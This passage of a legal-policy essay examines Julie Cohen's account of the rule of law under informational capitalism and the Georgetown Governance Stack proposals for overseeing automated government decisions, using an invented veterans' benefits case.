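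In her reply to Hildebrandt, Cohen treats oversight by courts as one means among others of restraining power. Suppose an agency replaced appeals with excellent continuous testing and its error rate fell by half. Power would be better restrained, on average, but a claimant could still lose her care without anyone having listened to her. Under Cohen's definition, it isn't clear what has gone wrong. She evidently cares about the problem, because early in the essay she asks how systems built for whole populations can give individuals and communities enough dignity and respect.

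Hildebrandt is closer to Waldron here. She cites him for the view that law's competing aims call for institutions that allow contestation, and that a correct theory won't reconcile them. A footnote in her lecture describes two conflicting rulings by a Dutch appeal court. In February 2014, the court held that an automated decision did not count as the decision of the civil servant responsible for it, because no human had intervened. In June, it reached the opposite result in a similar case, reasoning that the official was responsible for the system. The later ruling attributes the decision to an official, but it doesn't ensure that the official can explain the decision or is willing to reconsider it.

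Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, tries to combine both kinds of protection. In a 2019 article she described the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as "binary governance". It pairs individual rights resembling due process with systemic oversight, in which regulators and companies work together on audits, risk assessments and similar matters. Kaminski argues that only individual rights fully address the concern for dignity, while systemic oversight is better able to find errors and bias across a whole system.

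Cohen cites Kaminski's article among works that, in her view, use phrases like "collaborative governance" for practices involving almost no collaboration and even less accountability. This may well be a fair description of much corporate privacy compliance, but it overlooks Kaminski's own warning that collaboration between regulators and firms would fail without accountability to the public and to affected groups. Kaminski's combination of individual rights and systemic governance also fits the Idaho evidence better than either would alone. Individual claims forced the state to disclose its methods, but repairing the formula required work on the whole system. Cohen is right to worry about who controls systemic governance, but that is a reason to put public officials with real powers in charge of it, and it does not weaken the case for individual rights.

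### How much equality?

Cohen's third observation concerns rules that are regular but unjust. Besides court fines, she mentions election rules that look neutral but produce unequal turnout, and land-use and school regulations that reinforce economic inequality. She draws on Paul Gowder's *The Rule of Law in the Real World* (2016) for a criterion of equality. Gowder requires that officials stay within the rules and that people be able to learn the rules and argue about how they apply. He also requires that the state be able to justify the law's distinctions between people to everyone as equals. Cohen takes from him a demand that legal institutions counteract the hoarding of privileges, and then discusses systemic, distributive and intergenerational justice.

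That last step strengthens Raz's case for keeping the rule of law separate from justice. If every unfair distribution violates the rule of law, then calling a distribution a violation adds nothing to calling it unfair, and people who disagree about taxation or school funding will have the same disagreement in legal terms.

A narrower criterion would avoid this problem by counting inequality against the rule of law only when it prevents people from using the law or helps somebody escape it. Voting rules that shut people out would qualify, since those people lose their say over the law that binds them. So would a scoring manual that the agency's assessors can read but the claimant can't. A badly funded school would usually be a different kind of injustice. Cohen gives some support for this criterion when she writes that those with more knowledge and processing power will always be able to exploit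 gaps in information, and that the law may have to level the difference. She could adopt it and keep most of what she says about networked power, though she'd have to give up some of her examples.

Her "mid-level principles" would have to settle this sort of choice. They need to be specific enough for an engineer or auditor to tell whether a system complies, but general enough to outlast any particular software. "Restrain abuses of power" is too vague, and "publish the Idaho booklet" is too narrow. An intermediate principle might be that no agency may bind a person by a score while withholding the instructions for producing it. (This wording is an illustration, not Cohen's.) An agency could write the principle into a purchasing contract, and a vendor who refused it would lose the sale before the agency came to depend on the tool. Cohen expects designers to revise such principles whenever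 powerful users find a way around them.

Reviewers noticed the lack of such detail in the book. The communication scholar Patricia Aufderheide, in her review *Julie E. Cohen, Between Truth and Power* (2019), admired its account of how law had helped the new economy but thought it left the specifics of reform vague. She contrasted it with Nicolas Suzor's *Lawless* (2019), which has an agenda for setting new expectations of platforms and using political institutions to enforce them. She also noted that Cohen starts from human rights in order to reach collective protection, although international law still frames human rights as belonging to individuals. This is awkward for Cohen because she thinks individual privacy rights can't control systems that work on whole populations.

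Hildebrandt objected in Jotwell that lawyers would have to build checks into the technical architecture as well as into institutions. She pointed to the European duty of "data protection by design", which makes such safeguards legally enforceable. In her 2021 essay, Cohen partly addresses this objection by calling for public scrutiny of how designers build and optimise these systems, though she doesn't discuss either review. She makes less progress on Aufderheide's point, saying that an equality criterion needs mid-level principles but leaving most of them for others to write.

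## What institutions do Cohen and her co-authors propose?

Cohen closes *Between Truth and Power* with a short chapter called "Countermovements, Now and Then". She takes the idea of a countermovement from the economic historian Karl Polanyi. His *The Great Transformation* (1944) described how nineteenth-century market society came to treat labour, land and money as ordinary goods for sale. People whose lives this disrupted pushed back, and over several decades won factory laws, trade union rights and social insurance. Cohen thinks informational capitalism calls for a similar response. Reformers in the industrial age had to invent institutions as well as pass laws, and she wants today's reformers to do the same.

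The chapter gives a general direction for new institutions but hardly any plans. It doesn't specify who would hear an appeal against an automated decision, or what powers a new regulator would have. Polanyi's history can't settle these questions either. He saw fascism as one response to the same crisis, so a countermovement can also build terrible institutions.

Cohen has since worked on the plans with others in the Governance Stack project at Georgetown. Georgetown Law's *The Redesigning the Governance Stack Project* (2026) lists papers on six "pillars": regulatory monitoring, government technology, policymaking, public inclusion, legitimacy and accountability, and enforcement. Every paper that sets out these designs has several authors, plus co-signers who support it overall but don't necessarily agree with every idea, so no particular proposal can be attributed to Cohen alone.

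### What an agency owes the public

The fifth paper, *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, dated 5 May 2026, comes closest to Cohen's earlier writing on the rule of law. In it, Cohen and colleagues argue that lawyers still judge agencies by how well they imitate courts. But an agency often has to act on probabilities, before the evidence is complete, and it can't justify a rule about a future risk the way a judge justifies a verdict. Hearings and appeals also work poorly as the main way to correct an automated system, because the mistake may lie in data assembled long before the claimant applied. And companies can use each extra procedural stage to delay a rule they dislike.

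They would hold agencies to three requirements instead. The first, "transparency and demystification", would have agencies regularly explain their work in terms that the people affected can understand. Citizens now often have to decipher a technical notice in the government's official journal or request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act.

"Care and respect" covers accuracy and efficiency, but it also requires an agency to attend to everyone its decisions affect, treat them with dignity and admit its mistakes. An agency can make some errors and remain legitimate, provided it corrects them and they don't keep affecting the same group.

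"Oversight" means that officials who seriously abuse their powers face consequences fixed in advance. Cohen and colleagues doubt that publishing information is enough to make agencies change.

They then apply these ideas to decisions about individuals. A claimant might want to know how a system reached her result and which facts would have changed it. She might also want a human to review the result, or to challenge the training data or the original purchase of the system. Congress could create a separate right for each of these, but Cohen and her colleagues expect the extra procedure would overwhelm the programme and delay everybody's benefits.

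Cohen and her co-authors divide the work between trained staff and a team that checks the whole system. The staff would guide applicants through the process. They could not change a decision, but they could flag a troubling one to the team. The team would compare results across groups every month and study most appeals together. Human experts would also decide a sample of cases without seeing the computer's answer, because a reviewer who has seen it may simply go along with it. When the team found a pattern of errors, the agency would rework every affected case, reverse wrongful denials and apologise, without waiting for each person to complain. Senior officials and designers would have to go through the automated process themselves.

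Two new federal offices would support these reforms. One, the government information commission, would publish information about what agencies do and set standards for how agencies disclose it. Cohen and her colleagues take this idea from the law professor Margaret Kwoka. The proposals would also narrow the exemption that lets agencies withhold vendors' trade secrets.

The Office of Government Integrity would monitor how agencies use their computer systems and data. It would work with the inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, and could demand documents and testimony. It would also run test attacks on agencies' systems to find weaknesses before an intruder or a dishonest official did. Among other things, it would look for arrangements that hide unlawful conduct or concentrate too much power in one part of the executive branch.

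An office with access to every agency's systems could become dangerous, so its staff would be allowed to see who had used citizens' personal data but not the data itself. They could read other systems but not alter them, and intentionally copying data out would be a crime. Permanent logs would record everything they did, for a committee of legislators to review.

The office could not block anything, but it would report to the White House and Congress and, in the worst cases, immediately to the public as well. This is a sensible precaution, but it falls short of the authors' definition of oversight. Someone else would have to impose the consequences on officials, and Cohen and her co-authors do not say who.

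### Rules that agencies can revise

In the third paper, *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025) argue that agencies spend years perfecting a rule that may be out of date when it arrives. Their figures come from a 2009 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors found that 16 case-study rules took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. Cohen and colleagues present four years as the average for ordinary rulemaking in general, but 16 selected rules are not enough to show that, and the study was 16 years old when they used it. Still, even the fastest of these rules took about a year, and a platform company can redesign its product many times in that period.

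Cohen and her co-authors propose "iterative rulemaking", in which an agency would issue a rule sooner, watch its effects and update it periodically. The agency could put off dealing with some industry objections until a later round, when there was more evidence. The rule would stay in force even if the agency missed an update. For example, a regulator worried about harmful posts spreading too fast might cap how often users can repost a message, then raise or lower the cap as results came in.

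Cohen and her colleagues propose a "policy sandbox" in which an agency could try out closer supervision, whereas existing regulatory sandboxes usually relax the rules for companies testing new products. The agency would publish its plan, invite comments, and record what it was testing and how often it would review the results. It could not hand the experiment to a private vendor. Cohen and her colleagues also want Congress to override court decisions that obstruct such experiments, such as a 2020 appeals court ruling that struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission experiment with trading fees.

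They propose two further checks on companies. "Continuous adversarial testing" would require a company to notify regulators before launching or significantly changing certain systems. Government experts and approved outside researchers would then try to make the system fail, and would test it again as the company put it to new uses. For the riskiest systems, possibly including some automated decision-making models, Congress could require certification before sale, as it already does for new drugs and aircraft designs. Cohen and her colleagues admit that certification can be very slow, which is in tension with their complaint about delay. They hope that better-funded agencies and real-time monitoring would speed it up.

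### One benefits system, from purchase to correction

No single paper follows a system through all these stages, so this example is invented. A federal agency wants software to decide how many hours of home help each disabled veteran receives per week.

*Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes that officials first ask veterans and caseworkers what the programme should achieve and what would count as failure. According to a summary by Georgetown Law's *Redesigning the Governance Stack Project*, the inclusion paper also proposes involving the public from the agenda-setting stage. Under *Provisioning*, bidders would then have to explain how their product works, how they trained it and whether any part is a black box even to them. The agency could look up each vendor's record with other agencies. It would also make bidders give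 up trade-secret claims "to the greatest extent possible", a phrase that leaves a determined vendor, such as the owner of Idaho's scoring manual, some room to negotiate.

*Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2024), the first paper in the series, describes three levels of inspection. Investigators can run test cases through a system from outside, examine its data and settings, or demand everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. The last is expensive, and Cohen and her colleagues would mostly reserve it for cases where mistakes could be dire. They wrote this with private companies in mind, but the legitimacy paper calls for similar powers over agencies and their vendors. Extending adversarial testing to the veterans' system is an inference from the policymaking paper, which would require such testing of companies.

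Suppose the testers try cases involving many physical disabilities and find no serious problem, and the agency switches the system on. One veteran with a brain injury can cook and dress himself but forgets to turn off the stove. The software cuts his help from 20 hours a week to six. A staff member explains that the software gives little weight to a need for supervision. She flags his case but cannot change the result.

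He appeals, along with 2,000 of the 100,000 veterans in the programme. Veterans with memory problems make up 5 percent of the programme but file 300 of the appeals, when an even spread would give about 100. A hearing officer with one file would never see this pattern. Experts then decide several hundred similar cases without looking at the software's answers, and in half of them they grant more hours than the software did. The agency corrects the formula and reruns all 5,000 memory-problem cases, including those of the many veterans who never appealed.

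The sixth paper, *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 22 July 2026), proposes ways to deal with the vendor. All but the smallest technology companies would have to keep "diff maps", records of how a policy became code. An investigator could use one to find out who left supervision out of the formula, and why. If a company had broken the law, enforcers could order it to redesign the product or delete the model. If the vendor had done poor work without breaking the law, the agency would have to rely on its contract. Under the technology paper's proposals, that contract would let the agency withdraw when the system missed its targets.

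This process still leaves the veteran in a poor position, because Cohen and colleagues set no deadline for deciding pooled appeals and don't say whether he keeps his 20 hours of help while he waits. The central issue in *Goldberg* was whether benefits must continue until a hearing. If he loses those hours and later wins his appeal, the agency can't make up for the help he went without, as it could for missed payments.

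Pooling also does little for someone whose problem is unique, such as a veteran whose file contains another man's medical report. Cohen and her colleagues accept that the Constitution probably requires some appeals and would pool only "most" of them, but they give no rule for who gets an individual hearing.

Automatic correction can also hurt people, because a new formula might lower some veterans' hours while raising others'. Cohen and colleagues would tilt the system in the applicant's favour, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. A simple addition would be to keep each person's existing help in place until someone who can change the result has heard the case.

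Cary Coglianese, who thinks agencies can use machine learning under existing law, shares some of their concern. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), he wrote that people must still be able to deal with humans, express their views and have their predicaments acknowledged. The support staff in the legitimacy paper would meet much of that need, but they would not satisfy Jeremy Waldron, who wants the person affected to argue her case before someone who can decide it.

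### Who would control the faster agencies?

The proposals cover only federal agencies, but states run many benefit programmes, including Idaho's part of Medicaid. To reach those programmes, Congress would probably have to attach conditions to federal funding. The policymaking and legitimacy papers also exclude law enforcement and border control, because Cohen and colleagues think those activities raise very different questions of due process. The exclusion is prudent, since few people would want the police to have experimental powers with fewer appeals, but it leaves out areas where an automated mistake can get someone locked up.

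Even within these limits, a faster agency could also do harm sooner. The legitimacy paper proposes letting Congress tell an agency to watch for signs of a broad danger, such as social media's effects on mental health. When the signs passed a threshold, the agency could demand information from companies and order changes to their products. Companies could challenge the agency's choice of warning signs and its decision about whom to cover only when they appealed a later action. A president who disliked a platform's politics could use this power against it.

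Cohen and her colleagues reject the theory that a president's election is enough to make agencies legitimate. In the policymaking paper, they call prior authorisation by Congress "non-negotiable" and insist that people still be able to challenge experiments in court. They would also forbid loyalty oaths to the president and restore job protections that the second Trump administration removed from career officials in policy roles.

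These safeguards help most when Congress is willing to defend them. Cohen and her co-authors doubt that Congress is a strong enough check, which is partly why they propose an independent integrity office. But they also report that the same administration dismissed most agencies' inspectors general, and a president willing to do that might try to dismiss the head of the new office. Whether he could depends partly on the Constitution, so a statute alone cannot guarantee the office's independence.

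Congress would also have to pass most of the programme. Cohen and colleagues say they are less concerned for now with cost or with challenges under existing law, and that any law that conflicts with their proposals should change. That is a fair way to start a design, but it postpones the hardest part. Even without a new statute, an agency could probably include the questions for bidders in its next tender, or run blind audits and publish the results.

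Recent Supreme Court decisions create different kinds of obstacles. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Court held that a statute did not let the Federal Trade Commission recover money for consumers the way it had been. Congress could reverse that by rewriting the statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The legitimacy paper cites *Chevron* in support of judicial deference, but it calls for judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of the *evidence*. *Loper Bright* does not rule out that kind of deference, and it still lets Congress give agencies discretion in clear terms.

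Rulings based on the Constitution are harder to get around because Congress cannot override them with an ordinary statute. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that people facing civil penalties for securities fraud have a right to a jury trial, which limits how far Congress can let agencies impose fines through their own proceedings.

Georgetown Law scheduled a public symposium on the project for 18 and 19 September 2026. The announced speakers included Kwoka and Margot Kaminski, whose account of collaborative governance Cohen had criticised. At least five other speakers had co-signed the legitimacy paper, so the programme leaned towards people who already supported the project.

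People who build government software raise a tougher objection, that more oversight produces worse technology. The web guide *What can you do?* draws this conclusion and reports that one digital leader counted 87 documents, eleven formal reviews and 21 oversight roles on a single project. It advises overseers to log in and try the product. Cohen and colleagues agree with much of this. In the technology paper, they describe a team that had to build an obsolete component into an update for GPS satellites because an official framework required it, and the satellites were launched without the update.

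Yet the papers together call for at least eight new federal bodies, counting the two offices in the legitimacy paper. Some would replace existing arrangements, such as a new technology hub that would take over coordination now shared by several offices. Cohen and her co-authors also want to cut old reporting requirements so that development teams can change course. Congress would have to make those cuts when it created the new offices, or the next software team could face the 21 old overseers and several new ones.
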